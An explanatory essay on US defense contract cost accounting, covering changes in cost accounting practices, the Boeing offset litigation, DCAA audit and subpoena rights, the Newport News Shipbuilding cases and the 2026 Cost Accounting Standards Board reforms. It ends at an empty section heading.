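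One official's judgment can therefore determine who pays for a change in method. If a better allocation base would add $3 million to the cost of existing contracts, the government pays that amount if the contracting officer finds the change desirable, and the company pays it otherwise. A company that expects the officer to decide against it has a reason to keep an inferior method for as long as it remains lawful.

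The company applies a change in accounting method only to future costs and amends its disclosure statement. Redstone GCI's *Cost Accounting Standards Board (CASB) Makes Progress on Conforming CAS to GAAP* (2026), an article by a consulting firm for contractors, puts the normal notice period at 60 days. For a unilateral change, the company also estimates the *cost impact*, the effect on what the government pays, as either a rough total or a detailed calculation.

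One agency normally takes the lead for all agencies that have contracts with the company. Its officials decide whether an effect is large enough to pursue by considering the sum involved, whether small effects add up, and whether an adjustment would cost more to process than it would recover. The parties can make a settlement final even if the estimate later proves wrong. If they cannot agree, the matter becomes a formal contract dispute.

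A company that breaks a Standard, or departs from its own practice without going through this process, must repay the increased cost with interest from the date of the government's payment. The government may not recover more than its increased cost "in the aggregate". Under full coverage, that limit does not apply if the company knew, or should have known, about a change when it negotiated the price and failed to disclose it.

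### A change that moves $4 million

Suppose a company has fixed-price contracts whose prices include $10 million for overhead, and cost-reimbursement contracts that are charged another $6 million. It then chooses a new allocation base that moves $4 million of overhead from the fixed-price contracts to the cost-reimbursement ones. If nobody adjusts the contracts, the government's payments, excluding profit, change as follows.

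| Contracts | Overhead before | Overhead after | Government pays before | Government pays after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price | $10 million | $6 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost-reimbursement | $6 million | $10 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| Total | $16 million | $16 million | $16 million | $20 million |

The company's overhead is still $16 million, but the government pays $20 million.

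Part 9903 measures the increase on the cost-reimbursement contracts as the difference between what the government pays and what it would have paid without the change, which is $4 million. When a company departs from its practices on a fixed-price contract, the regulation compares the agreed price with the price the parties would have agreed to if the company had estimated by the method it actually used. Applying that comparison here also gives $4 million, because the new method would have put only $6 million of overhead in the price. The 2005 version of Part 30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation likewise treated a fall in the estimated cost of a fixed-price contract as an increased cost to the government when the change was unilateral.

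Adding the two figures gives $8 million, twice what the government has lost. If the government recovered that sum, it would pay $12 million for $16 million of overhead. It would pay the full $16 million if the company used either method throughout. Adding the figures is a mistake because it prices the fixed-price contracts as if the company had always used the new method, and the cost-reimbursement contracts as if the company had never adopted it.

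An official example in Part 9903 supports the lower figure. In the example, a single change raises what the government pays on some of a contractor's contracts under the Standards and lowers what it pays on others. The government requires no adjustment if the decreases at least equal the increases and the parties agree on the method. In the $4 million case, the fixed prices do not fall automatically, so nothing yet offsets the increase. Once the contracting officer lowers them by $4 million, the decrease offsets the increase and the company owes nothing more.

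The regulation also protects the government from paying a larger profit than the parties expected. If they set profit at 10% of estimated cost, the new method would have lowered the fixed price by $4.4 million.

### Whether savings can offset costs

The official example concerns one change that affects several contracts. It does not settle what happens when a company makes several changes at once and some raise the government's costs while others lower them.

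According to *Federal Circuit Revives Boeing's Challenge* (2020), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the accepted practice before 2005 was to net the increases against the savings. The council that maintains the federal purchasing rules then forbade this for unilateral changes. Contracting officers could combine the effects of separate changes only if every one of them raised the government's costs. In an example from a LexBlog article, some changes cost the government $1 million and others save it $20 million. The company owes $1 million, although the government is $19 million better off.

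Boeing made eight changes to its cost accounting practices at once in 2011, according to Crowell & Moring's *Third Time's A Charm?* (2024). Some raised the government's costs and others lowered them. In late 2016, the Defense Contract Management Agency demanded that Boeing pay the increases on one contract, with interest, according to the court opinion that Fed Circuit Blog reproduced.

Boeing sued, arguing that the rule breached its contract and was an illegal exaction, as Inside Government Contracts' *Federal Circuit Rejects Government's Waiver and Jurisdiction Defenses* (2020) explained. The law forbids the government from recovering more than its "aggregate increased cost", and the natural reading of "aggregate" favors Boeing. But the phrase might instead mean the total effect of one change across all contracts, which would allow the ban.

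A company might delay a change it needed to make anyway and use the savings to offset the cost of another change that benefits only itself. A defender of the ban could also cite this risk, but it seems a weak reason to charge companies for sets of changes that leave the government better off.

No court had ruled on the merits by October 2024, 13 years after the changes. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case in May 2019, ruling that a company must challenge such a rule before it receives the contract, according to Arnold & Porter's *COFC Decision on Offsetting Impact of Cost Accounting Practice Changes* (2019). The Federal Circuit revived the case on appeal in 2020. The lower court dismissed it again in 2022 without deciding whether the ban was lawful, as Arnold & Porter's *COFC's Long-Awaited Decision on Boeing* (2022) reported. In 2024 the Federal Circuit sent the case back again,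 after confirming that the lower court had the power to decide that question.

### What Congress changed

Congress addressed offsets in section 1806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. According to HKA, the section limits the government's recovery to the net increase from all the changes a company makes in the same fiscal year. The company with $1 million of increases and $20 million of savings would owe nothing.

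The fiscal-year limit is somewhat arbitrary. If the money-saving changes took effect a month into the next year, the company would apparently owe the full $1 million, so companies now have a reason to make their changes in the same fiscal year. The law required new adjustment rules by June 16, 2026. HKA thought the rules would probably apply from contractors' 2027 fiscal years, so they are unlikely to resolve the dispute over what Boeing did in 2011.

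Section 1806 also excludes firm-fixed-price contracts, and others not based on cost, from the calculation. If this exclusion covers the fixed-price contracts in the $4 million example, only the increase on the cost-reimbursement contracts counts, and the government recovers $4 million instead of $8 million.

The exclusion may weaken the government's protection when it negotiates a fixed price based on a company's cost estimate. A company could use a method that puts $10 million of overhead in the price and, after signing, switch to one that assigns $4 million of it to commercial products. The government would then pay $4 million more than the new method supports. Standard 401 still requires the company to estimate and record costs in the same way, but if the exclusion reaches such contracts, the government may have no money to recover after the change.

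While Congress narrowed what the government can recover, the Board made clear that the duty to disclose did not depend on the individual Standards. In July 2026 it withdrew Standards 408 and 411 and most of 404 and 409, which covered subjects such as depreciation and paid leave. It still expects contractors to disclose their practices in these areas, follow them consistently and bear the cost of changes they choose to make, even though GAAP now supplies the rules. Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411* (2026) noted that the Board exempted changes that result directly from the withdrawal of Standard 408.

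Redstone GCI says this appears to expand the government's power to recover money, because it seems to bring every GAAP accounting practice into the system. That may overstate what is new, since Part 9903 already defined a cost accounting practice broadly enough to include methods that no particular Standard governed. But as GAAP replaces more of the Standards, auditors will have to judge more changes that a company makes to its ordinary financial accounts, which its own financial auditors may already have accepted.

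## The case for a dedicated government auditor

A disclosure statement doesn't show that a company kept to its stated method, or that anyone worked the billed hours. The company's financial auditors may not notice either problem. If the company charges $5 million of wages to the wrong contract, for example, its total wage expense is still correct.

Supporters of DCAA argue that the customer therefore needs its own auditor. A company pays its financial auditors, whereas DCAA works for the government. Within the Department of Defense, DCAA reports to the Comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, rather than to the officials who buy weapons, so a program manager in a hurry to sign a contract has less power over the auditors.

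DCAA also specializes. It oversees about 9,000 contractors under much the same cost rules and returns to the large ones year after year. An auditor with last year's file can see that a cost has moved from one pool to another, which a newcomer would probably miss. A single auditor can also settle a plant's overhead rate once for every government contract there. Otherwise, agencies would repeat each other's work, and the law bars an agency from auditing indirect costs if the contracting officer finds that another federal audit from the past year would be sufficient.

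This closeness can bias an auditor. One who has spent ten years at the same shipyard may come to accept its habits, and one who works for the payer may question too many costs. The second risk is a good reason to leave the final decision to a contracting officer. But the advantages of a dedicated auditor would matter little if a company could refuse to show its records.

### Which records, and for how long

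Congress first gave the armed services a general right to audit contractors' books in 1948, after a scandal over General Bennett Meyers, a senior buyer of military aircraft. As Judge Wilkinson (1988) recounted in *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company*, Meyers apparently had a financial interest in a company that made aircraft parts. The company allegedly charged as business expenses his personal use of a Cadillac, a $10,000 redecoration of his apartment, and travel that never took place. The redecoration could have passed for an ordinary business expense in a ledger, so an auditor would have needed the decorator's invoice to see what it was.

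The current law, section 3841 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Examination of records of contractor*), defines records as books, documents, accounting procedures and practices, and other data in any form. The type of contract determines what the government may examine.

| Type of contract | What the department's auditors may examine |
|---|---|
| Payment depends on actual costs or hours | The plant and the contractor's records |
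| Fixed price, with certified cost data | Records related to the proposal, the negotiations, the price and the performance of the work |
| Fixed price, without certified cost data | Nothing under this section |

The first row covers cost-reimbursement contracts and several related types, such as incentive contracts, in which the two sides usually share savings and overruns. The second row applies when the company had to certify that the cost data behind its price were accurate, complete and current. Congress added this audit right in 1968, with Senator Proxmire as its Senate sponsor, so that auditors could check after the award what the company had known when it negotiated.

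GAO has a separate right of access that covers more contracts but fewer records. It may examine records directly pertinent to any contract that an agency awarded by a method other than sealed bidding, including a fixed-price contract without certified data, and may interview the contractor's current employees about the transactions. It cannot make a contractor create records it would not otherwise keep.

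Contractors also accept these rights when they sign a contract. The standard audit clause, FAR's *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), requires a company with a cost-type contract to keep records "sufficient to reflect properly all costs claimed". It lets the government inspect, at reasonable times, the parts of the plant used for the contract. If a contract requires cost, funding or performance reports, the government may also examine the records behind them, even when the price is fixed. The company must include the same terms in its larger subcontracts of these kinds.

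The right normally lasts until three years after the final payment. A company that signs a contract in 2026 and receives the last payment in 2035 must keep the records available until 2038. Records that bear on a dispute must stay available until the dispute ends. The law exempts small purchases, utility services at public rates, and some contracts below $7.5 million with small businesses and companies new to defense work.

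If a company refuses to provide records, DCAA's director may issue a subpoena, which a federal court can enforce. The director may not delegate this power. Congress created it in 1986 to obtain records that the auditors already had a right to see, and a House report explained that it did not give them access to any others. A parallel law lets the head of a civilian agency ask DCAA's director to issue a subpoena on that agency's behalf.

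### One audit from start to finish

DCAA uses these rights mainly for the *incurred cost audit*, in which it checks what a company actually spent in a year. Suppose the plant in the earlier example does all its government work on cost-reimbursement contracts and keeps the $40 million cost of employing people in a separate pool. It spreads this pool over 2 million direct labor hours, at $20 an hour. Government contracts used 1.2 million of those hours, so the government's share is $24 million.

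During the year, the company sends in regular bills, called vouchers, at estimated overhead rates. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a set of defense contracting rules in force since March, sets out the current procedure. (The Department of Defense's own documents have used that name since September 2025.) Auditors review a sample of the vouchers before payment, and the rest go straight to the office that pays them. Any voucher can still be audited later.

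The company normally files a submission with its actual costs within six months after the year ends. It lists the direct costs of each contract, the contents of each overhead pool, the allocation bases and the resulting final rates. A senior manager certifies that the overhead is allowable.

DCAA sorts submissions by risk and audits only a sample of the low-risk ones. The contracting officer can settle the others without a full audit. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025) found that DCAA had largely cleared its backlog of these audits by the end of fiscal year 2018, and DCAA officials gave much of the credit to sampling. Sampling lets auditors spend their time where errors are likely to be large. But some companies' rates become final without anyone tracing a single charge, so the system relies partly on companies not knowing whether DCAA will choose them. Since 2020 the law has required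 the Defense Department to use commercially accepted standards of risk and materiality in these audits. The department must also finish each audit within a year of receiving an adequate submission.

Suppose DCAA selects the plant. The auditor checks that the submission agrees with the company's ledgers and then picks individual charges to trace. One of them is $10,800 for 120 hours of an engineer's time on a Navy contract. The auditor traces it from the ledger to the payroll and then to the engineer's time cards, which show that she spent those hours on a commercial product. The Navy should not pay the $10,800 or the $2,400 of overhead that went with the hours, at $20 an hour. For a purchased part, the auditor would look for the order, the supplier's invoice, and evidence that the company received and paid for the part.

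The auditor also tests the pools and the bases, because tracing individual charges would not reveal a fault in how the company divides its overhead. In the people pool, the auditor finds $1 million spent on entertaining customers, which is unallowable. The auditor then compares the labor hours in the base with the payroll and finds that the company left out 80,000 hours of commercial repair work.

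| People pool | Cost in pool | Hours in base | Rate per hour | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the company claimed it | $40 million | 2.00 million | $20.00 | $24.0 million |
| Without the entertainment | $39 million | 2.00 million | $19.50 | $23.4 million |
| With the missing hours as well | $39 million | 2.08 million | $18.75 | $22.5 million |

The missing hours account for $0.9 million of the overcharge and the entertainment for $0.6 million. The entertainment is easier to find because a restaurant invoice looks out of place in an overhead account. An auditor who reads only the cost pool won't notice the missing hours, since every cost in the pool may be real and allowable.

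At this stage, the auditor can compare the company's allocation with its disclosure statement. If the statement describes the base as all direct labor hours at the plant, the company has broken its own stated method. The auditor can also use the statement to look for costs in the pool that the company has charged directly elsewhere, as Shipbuilder Y did with its supervisors.

The auditors question $1.5 million of overhead, along with the engineer's time, in a report to the contracting officer, who negotiates the final rates with the company. The officer might reject the entertainment costs but accept the company's argument that the repair crews had their own supervisors and belonged in a separate pool. The government would then recover $0.6 million of the overhead, and the auditors would say that the officer had "sustained" 40% of the questioned overhead.

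Besides advising, auditors can withhold payment, at least temporarily. Under the Department of War's rules, they may issue a notice that suspends or disapproves a doubtful cost and deducts it from what the government pays. The contractor can ask the contracting officer to reverse the deduction, but the government holds the money in the meantime. In some cases the auditor also settles the year's overhead rates directly with the contractor and issues the same notice if they can't agree.

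Contracting officers at the Defense Contract Management Agency may also settle a contract's costs before the audit, whatever the amount, without waiting for the year's final rates. This closes old contracts sooner, but if an auditor later finds an error in those rates, the amount the government paid on those contracts will probably not change.

### Checking labor while people are working

The engineer's time cards settled the question above because she had filled them in honestly. If she had written the Navy's contract number on them, they would have matched the ledger and the payroll, and the audit would have found nothing. Unlike a supplier's invoice, which comes from another company, a time card comes from the contractor's own staff. The audit takes place a year or more later, when the engineer may not remember what she did on a particular day.

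DCAA therefore checks some labor while the work is going on. In an unannounced check, an auditor picks employees from the payroll, finds them at their desks or benches, and asks what they are doing and which job they are charging. The auditor compares the answers with the employees' time records and with the kind of work the contract calls for. The check can show that a worker doesn't exist, that a supervisor tells people which charge number to write down, or that employees fill in their timecards a week late from memory.

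Surprise matters because a company with a week's notice could correct its time cards and prepare its staff. Even a surprise visit covers only the people the auditor meets that day. Visits are also less effective for office work than for welding, because an engineer at a screen may be working on either of two similar products, and the auditor may have to take her word for which one.

Business system audits apply the same idea to the company's procedures. An auditor might test whether the accounting system stops employees from charging a closed contract, or records who changed a time card and why. The contracting officer then approves or disapproves the system. If the controls work, auditors can rely more on the company's records and test fewer individual charges. GAO found that the end of the backlog had freed DCAA's staff for these and other complex audits. DCAA's *MRDS*, its list of current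 audit guidance, includes revised instructions for business system audits from May 2025.

Contractors find these reviews burdensome, and the department has shown some sympathy. In an open letter in the summer of 2026, its acquisition chief and acting comptroller asked companies to suggest by August 31 how to simplify the data and audit requirements for business systems (Vergun, 2026, *War Department Releases Open Letter to Defense Industry Stakeholders*).

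### What Newport News Shipbuilding could keep to itself

The limits on DCAA's access come mainly from a dispute in the 1980s. Newport News Shipbuilding did about 98% of its work for the US government, much of it on cost-type contracts, and DCAA kept a large staff at the yard. The company also had nine internal auditors, who reviewed its departments and advised management on improving them. In October 1986, DCAA subpoenaed the internal auditors' schedules, working papers and reports, along with a record of what management had done in response, but the company refused to hand them over.

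The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the company in January 1988. It held that the law gave DCAA access to objective information about the costs of government contracts. The internal audits did not qualify because they covered whole departments rather than particular contracts and contained the staff's opinions.

DCAA had argued that it was entitled to the reports because nearly all the company's work was for the government. Wilkinson conceded that this had "a certain common sense appeal" but found no legal basis for it, and asked how it would work at a company that did less government business. DCAA also argued that it had to see the internal auditors' work to judge whether their costs, which the government was paying through overhead, were proper. But overhead also paid for the company's executives and lawyers, and by that reasoning DCAA could have read everything they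 wrote. Wilkinson replied that DCAA could check the internal auditors' costs from their timesheets and expense vouchers, without reading their conclusions.

He also pointed out that DCAA could do the analysis itself, because it had the company's disclosed accounting practices and the same original cost data as the internal auditors. This is true in principle, but internal auditors know where to look. If they had already reported that the pipe shop filled in its time cards late, DCAA might need months to discover the same thing without the report. On the other hand, internal auditors may write less frankly if they expect the customer to read their reports, and the company would then lose a way to correct its own mistakes.

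Under the ruling, the government could still seek internal audits through the department's Inspector General, who investigates fraud and waste and has much broader subpoena power. Both sides appeared to agree that this power extended to internal audits.

The second case concerned tax returns, financial statements and supporting papers, which DCAA had subpoenaed in February 1987. Newport News argued that DCAA could see only records that the company had used to calculate or allocate contract costs. A lower court agreed, but the appeals court reversed in December 1988. Wilkinson (1988), again writing the opinion, held in the second *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* that DCAA could subpoena objective facts that helped it verify costs, even if the company had not used them to prepare its bills.

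His examples show why an auditor needs such records. A contractor that charges the government for a warehouse and sublets part of it owes the government credit for the rent. The overhead account may show only the cost of the warehouse, but the financial statements should show the rental income. A tax return shows how much the company deducted for advertising, which the auditor can compare with the amount the company removed from its government bills as unallowable. A return may also reveal that a supplier belongs to the same corporate group, in which case the contractor ordinarily may not charge the government for that supplier's profit.

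Newport News objected that the papers were confidential. Wilkinson answered that every audit involves information the company regards as confidential, and that DCAA doesn't publish it or pass it to competitors. He also noted that tax returns are fairly reliable evidence because false ones carry serious penalties. A company that wants to report a high cost in its contract bills and a different figure on its taxes has to reconcile the two.

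The two sides still disagreed over what the rulings meant, as the district court recorded in *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding & Dry Dock Co*. The company handed over most of the records but withheld some of the working papers for its tax returns and financial statements because it said they contained subjective information. The district court ordered it to produce them, and the Fourth Circuit appeals court agreed in *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* (1990). A company therefore can't withhold a financial record merely because preparing it required judgment. However, the 1990 decision was unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent.

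Internal audit reports remained a source of conflict. Thomas Lemmer, a lawyer quoted in *DCAA's Focus on Internal Audits Could Incite Legal Battles*, said that contractors had long cited the two 1988 decisions when they refused to share them. Only the first decision helps the contractors. It rested partly on the words "books and records", which Wilkinson took to mean cost and financial data. In 1994, Congress gave the law its current, much wider definition of records. DCAA could use that change to argue for more access, but the court also relied on the law's purpose of verifying costs, which the new definition doesn't clearly alter.

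GAO's *Defense Contract Audits* (2011) called for DCAA to improve its access to and use of companies' internal audit reports. Congress responded with section 832 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013. It requires DCAA to record in writing why it needs a report to evaluate a company's business systems, and to keep a copy of the request and the company's answer, including any reasons for a refusal. DCAA may use the report only to assess the company's internal controls and the reliability of its systems. If DCAA finds the controls sound, it can reduce its own testing, though the internal reports can't be the only basis for that finding.

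The section does not require companies to hand over the reports. In a law firm's article, *DCAA Wants Your Internal Audit Reports*, Simmons (2014) wrote that many contractors were still unwilling to do so and had good reasons. A company with sound controls may face less testing if it shares its reports, but one with poor controls has strong reason to refuse, and its reports are the ones auditors most need.

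### Taking cost data straight from the books

All these arrangements depend on an auditor asking for a record and the company producing it. On August 18, 2026, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg told the Department of War's acquisition chief to "explore" a more direct method, using software links to pull cost information from contractors' financial systems (*Supplier Cost and Pricing Transparency*, 2026). He presented the links as a way to reduce companies' compliance costs.

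The memo also sets a new expectation for negotiations over products and services worth $10 million or more. Contracting officers must have the actual costs of the main contractor and its suppliers at every tier, whether or not the law requires certified data. Only commercial off-the-shelf items are exempt. Feinberg wrote that thousands of required cost reports on major programs were overdue, and gave contractors 30 days to submit them. For noncommercial purchases from a single supplier where such reports are not in use, DCAA is to help compare actual costs with the prices the department paid.

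The new demands go well beyond the rights in section 3841, which gives the department's auditors no access to a fixed-price contract without certified data. A memo to the department's own officials can't create that access by itself. Wilkinson accepted in 1988 that the government could obtain even internal audits if a law or contract term clearly provided for it, so the department could write the demands into future contracts, but a supplier with plenty of commercial customers could then decline to sign.

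Industry objected at once. The Aerospace Industries Association, whose members include the larger contractors, said that detailed cost disclosures at every tier could add years to purchases and make equipment harder to deliver. David Berteau, a former defense acquisition official, said the memo and two other recent messages overlooked existing protections against unreasonable prices and suggested that the department didn't trust industry. John Weiler, who heads a council on buying information technology, predicted that companies new to defense would reject the demands, leaving the established contractors with less competition. Miller (2026) reported all three objections in *Three Initiatives Causing Industry New Concerns About DoD Acquisition Reforms* and noted that it was unclear whether the requirements would apply to existing contracts.

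The association did not show how it arrived at its estimate of "years", and automatic transfers might well be quicker than the current reports. Weiler's objection is stronger, because even POGO accepted that cost rules are unnecessary where an agency pays a market price, and the memo's threshold covers many such purchases.

Contractors also fear what else a permanent link might expose. When DCAA issues a subpoena, a judge can consider whether the records are relevant and whether the demand is too broad, as the Fourth Circuit did. With a continuous feed, there may be no separate demand for a judge to examine. In *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems* (Jamison, 2026), John Ferrari, a retired Army major general, took the milder view that the system could standardize how companies report their costs without giving the department unrestricted access. The memo doesn't specify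 whether access would be restricted, how the system would work, or who would pay for it.

A link would help most with late reports and with errors that a computer can detect, such as the 80,000 hours missing from the plant's allocation base. It would not reveal that an engineer had written the wrong contract number on her time card, because the feed would contain the same wrong number. The department would still need people to visit the plant and judge whether a cost belongs in a pool.

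In September, Feinberg signed another memo with an opposing aim, which the Department of War's *Deputy Secretary of War Directs Actions to Foster One Strong Industrial Base* described as removing accounting, audit and compliance barriers.

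## The case for commercial accounting and private audits instead

In the September memo, Feinberg takes the critics' side in an argument that began before the Standards existed. They say a company that keeps its accounts under GAAP and pays an independent firm to audit them should not need a second set of books and a second auditor to sell to the government.

Advocates of commercial accounting have in mind a company that does little government work. Suppose an electronics maker with $2 billion in commercial sales considers a five-year, $50 million contract to develop a radar component. Its accounts show what it pays its engineers but not which project each one worked on, because no commercial customer pays by the hour. To take the contract, it needs time sheets, a way to separate unallowable costs such as entertainment, and cost estimates that match its records item by item. If this costs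 $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, the company spends $8 million over five years, or 16% of the contract's value.

A contractor with $4 billion of defense work a year could spend $10 million, or 0.25% of its sales, on the same tasks. It also recovers much of the money, because accounting is an ordinary overhead cost and the government pays its share. A newcomer may have to build part of its system before it knows whether it will win a contract. Critics conclude that rules written to restrain the large contractors also protect them from competition.

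GAO interviewed 12 companies for a 2017 report on why some firms avoid defense work. One said that it had needed 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars to prepare a defense proposal. It had used three part-time employees, two months and a few thousand dollars for a commercial contract on a similar product. This is one company's account, and it covers everything in a defense bid, not only the accounting. Still, even a modest part of that difference could deter a company.

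Some companies respond by putting their government work in a separate division. The commercial side then escapes most of the rules, but the government loses much of what it wanted from a commercial supplier, such as shared engineers and large-scale purchasing.

Established contractors complain too. In May 2025, a committee of FEI, a finance executives' association, asked for changes to rules that it said raised the cost of defense purchases and kept commercial companies out (FEI 2025). The committee's members come from more than two dozen major companies that supply the government. Their request suggests that the rules don't mainly protect such companies from competition, though the companies may value the savings more than the protection, or may not expect many new rivals.

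The exemption for commercial products also weakens the critics' case. The electronics maker can sell the department a part from its catalog without changing its accounting. It needs the extra accounting only when it develops or adapts a product for the government and that product has no market price.

### What the burden costs

The most quoted estimate comes from *The DoD Regulatory Cost Premium* (1994), a study of ten contractor sites by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand and the consulting firm TASC for the Department of Defense. The firms estimated that, compared with good commercial practice, defense rules added an average of 18% to *value-added cost*, which excludes purchased materials and subcontracts. They attributed the increase to more than 120 separate requirements and relied heavily on the contractors' own staff for the estimates.

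Most of the 18% had causes other than government accounting, though people sometimes quote the whole figure as the cost of that accounting. The table applies some of the study's percentages to a hypothetical $1 billion contract in which materials and subcontracts make up half the cost.

| Requirement | Addition to value-added cost | On $500 million of value-added cost |
|---|---|---|
| All defense rules together | 18% | $90 million |
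| The military quality-control specification | 1.7% | $8.5 million |
| Certified cost data for negotiations | 1.3% | $6.5 million |
| The Standards | 0.7% | $3.5 million |
| Dealing with DCAA and contract administrators | 0.7% | $3.5 million |

The Standards and the auditors together account for less than a twelfth of the premium. The Standards alone add about a third of one percent to the total cost of this contract.

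The study is fairly good evidence that defense rules as a whole were expensive in 1994, but weaker evidence about the cost of any single rule. The contractors had an interest in reporting a high figure, and they had to imagine how they would have worked without the rule. Two rules can require the same time sheet, in which case repealing only one saves nothing. The figures are also old, and the department canceled the costliest item, the quality-control specification, two years later.

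The study may also have missed the harm critics care about most, because all ten sites already did defense work. Their staff could not say how many other companies had stayed away, or how much the lack of competition cost the department.

The estimate also leaves out benefits. If the Standards cost $3.5 million on a contract and prevent a $5 million overcharge, they are worth having. Nobody knows how often they save more than they cost, and Rickover's estimate of the savings was no better supported than the critics' claims about cost.

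Congress called for a new review in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016, which led to the Section 809 Panel, a group of procurement experts that published its reports in 2018 and 2019. The panel recommended that the Standards apply only to contracts above $25 million, and that full coverage begin at $100 million. It also proposed that DCAA replace its 18 criteria for judging a contractor's accounting system with seven, modeled on the audits of internal controls that public companies undergo. It recommended that private accounting firms do some of DCAA's audits.

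The panel relied mainly on interviews, legal analysis and its members' experience, so its work is better evidence of where the rules caused friction than of how much money they wasted. Its proposals matter partly because Congress later adopted one of its two thresholds and went beyond the other.

### What GAAP covers

The critics have good grounds for saying that some of the Standards repeated GAAP. Suppose a company buys a machine for $12 million and expects to use it for ten years. Under GAAP, it records the machine as an asset and charges $1.2 million a year for depreciation. A government rule that required charges of $1.3 million in the early years and less in the later ones would create extra work without changing the $12 million total over the machine's life.

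But someone still has to decide which contracts bear this year's $1.2 million. Defenders of the Standards reply that GAAP does not divide costs among contracts. GAO agreed in a report of December 3, 2026 that the two sets of rules serve different purposes, but added that the differences between them had narrowed enough to drop some of the Standards.

The defenders' reply is slightly too strong, because GAAP does require some allocation. A manufacturer must include a share of factory overhead in the value of its unsold goods, and a company that builds something over several years may need to track the costs of that contract to work out how much revenue to report. But GAAP leaves companies a wide choice of methods. The plant in the earlier example could assign either $60 million or $30 million of its overhead to government work and still report the same $100 million of overhead for the year.

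The Board's rule changes in 2026 mostly follow this distinction between measuring costs and dividing them. Its July rule, which took effect on August 7, was meant to lower barriers for companies new to government work (Smith, 2026, *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP*). On September 1, the Board issued its rule on Standard 407 and a separate rule on thresholds (*Cost Accounting Standards Board Issues Two New Final Rules*, 2026).

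| Status after the 2026 rules | Standards | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 408, 411 | Paid leave; cost of materials |
| Mostly withdrawn | 404, 407, 409 | Which purchases count as long-term assets; preset standard costs; depreciation |
| Still in force | 401, 402, 405, 406 | Consistency; unallowable costs; the accounting year |
| Still in force | 403, 410, 418, 420 | Dividing head-office, administrative, overhead, bid and research costs |
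| Still in force | 412 to 417 | Pensions, deferred pay, insurance and the cost of capital |

The Board cut five Standards, but none of the four for dividing shared costs. The critics' claim of duplication was therefore right about roughly a quarter of the Standards, but not about those that determine how much of a contractor's head-office costs a submarine contract pays for.

The cuts may not save contractors much. In comments reproduced by Pub K Group (2019), procurement lawyers agreed that Standards 408 and 409 were ready to be conformed to GAAP, but pointed out that both were already close to it and caused little controversy. They urged the Board to focus elsewhere. A company that already followed GAAP on paid leave gains little when the government drops a nearly identical requirement.

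The same lawyers raised a more important point about the burden of proof. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017, Congress ordered the Board to rely on commercial accounting "to the maximum extent practicable", as JD Supra's *CAS Madness Takes Its Toll* recounted. The lawyers feared that the Board would drop a Standard only on strong evidence that GAAP was substantially the same. They thought the law required the Board to drop a Standard unless there was strong evidence that GAAP would not achieve uniformity and consistency. For most of the Standards on dividing costs, the two tests would probably lead to the same result. The choice matters more for pensions and insurance, where GAAP has its own detailed rules.

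### What the Board kept

A provision on takeovers stayed in Standard 404. Suppose a shipyard bought a crane for $100 million and has used it only on cost-reimbursement contracts. It has charged the government $60 million in depreciation, which leaves the crane on its books at $40 million. Another company then buys the yard and values the crane at $90 million. Under GAAP, the new owner would depreciate the crane from $90 million, because its investors want to know what the owner paid. If the government accepted that figure, it would pay $150 million in all for a crane that cost $100 million. Under Standard 404, the new owner can charge the government only the remaining $40 million.

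The rules the Board kept in Standard 407 cover how costs are divided among jobs within a factory. Suppose a department plans for 100,000 hours of labor at $50 an hour but pays $55, and so spends $500,000 more than planned. If government jobs used 40% of the hours, under the rules they bear 40% of the extra cost, or $200,000. If the company charged them the full $500,000 instead, its total wage bill would still be correct and its shareholders would have no reason to object.

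Relying on GAAP also means accepting changes to it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes GAAP with investors in mind. In March 2019, the Cost Accounting Standards Board's staff asked what to do about new GAAP rules on revenue and leases, according to JD Supra. The new rules could affect the three-factor formula in Standard 403, whose factors include revenue and property and which divides a large residual pool.

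In the earlier example, the government segment had 60% of the payroll, 45% of the revenue and 30% of the property, so it bore 45% of the $40 million pool, or $18 million. If leased buildings started to count as property and raised the segment's share of property to 45%, it would bear 50%, or $20 million. The government would pay up to $2 million more even though the company had changed nothing. Such a change could just as easily lower the government's share, so this is not a reason to reject GAAP. But someone in the government has to watch for these effects, which reduces the saving.

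### What a financial audit would catch

Critics want the government to rely on private auditors as well as private accounting rules. Their argument is good where private auditors and DCAA test the same thing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a large public company's auditors to examine its internal controls. They may check, for instance, whether the company can pay a supplier without an invoice, or whether an employee can approve her own time card. If they tested these controls properly, DCAA gains little by testing them again.

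The argument is much weaker for overhead. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead an investor, and a common starting point for that threshold is 5% of profit before tax. For a company that earns $800 million before tax, that is $40 million. In the plant example, the $30 million that depends on the choice between labor hours and machine hours would fall below that threshold. The auditors would probably not count it as an error anyway, because the choice changes the company's reported profit only if it changes the government's payment. If the payment rises, the extra revenue looks to a financial auditor like any other amount the customer has agreed to pay.

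Sarbanes-Oxley does not require audits of private companies' internal controls, and many of the newcomers that the department hopes to attract are private. If the government relied on existing audits, it would have the least assurance about these newcomers, which are also the companies it knows least well.

The department can also hire private firms to do the government's own audits. In 2017, Congress told it to use qualified private auditors for some incurred cost audits. A firm hired this way works for the government and can test pools and allocation bases, as DCAA does. It may be quicker or cheaper than DCAA, but it will lack DCAA's long experience with a large contractor and may have other business with that contractor.

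The department could adopt private auditors or GAAP without the other, though critics often treat them as a single reform. A private firm could find the 80,000 commercial hours missing from the plant's labor base if a rule required the company to count them. The Navy's auditors found nothing wrong at Shipbuilder Y because they had only GAAP to apply. The rules therefore seem to matter more than who employs the auditor, as long as the company under audit does not choose and pay the firm.

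### How the critics' view became policy

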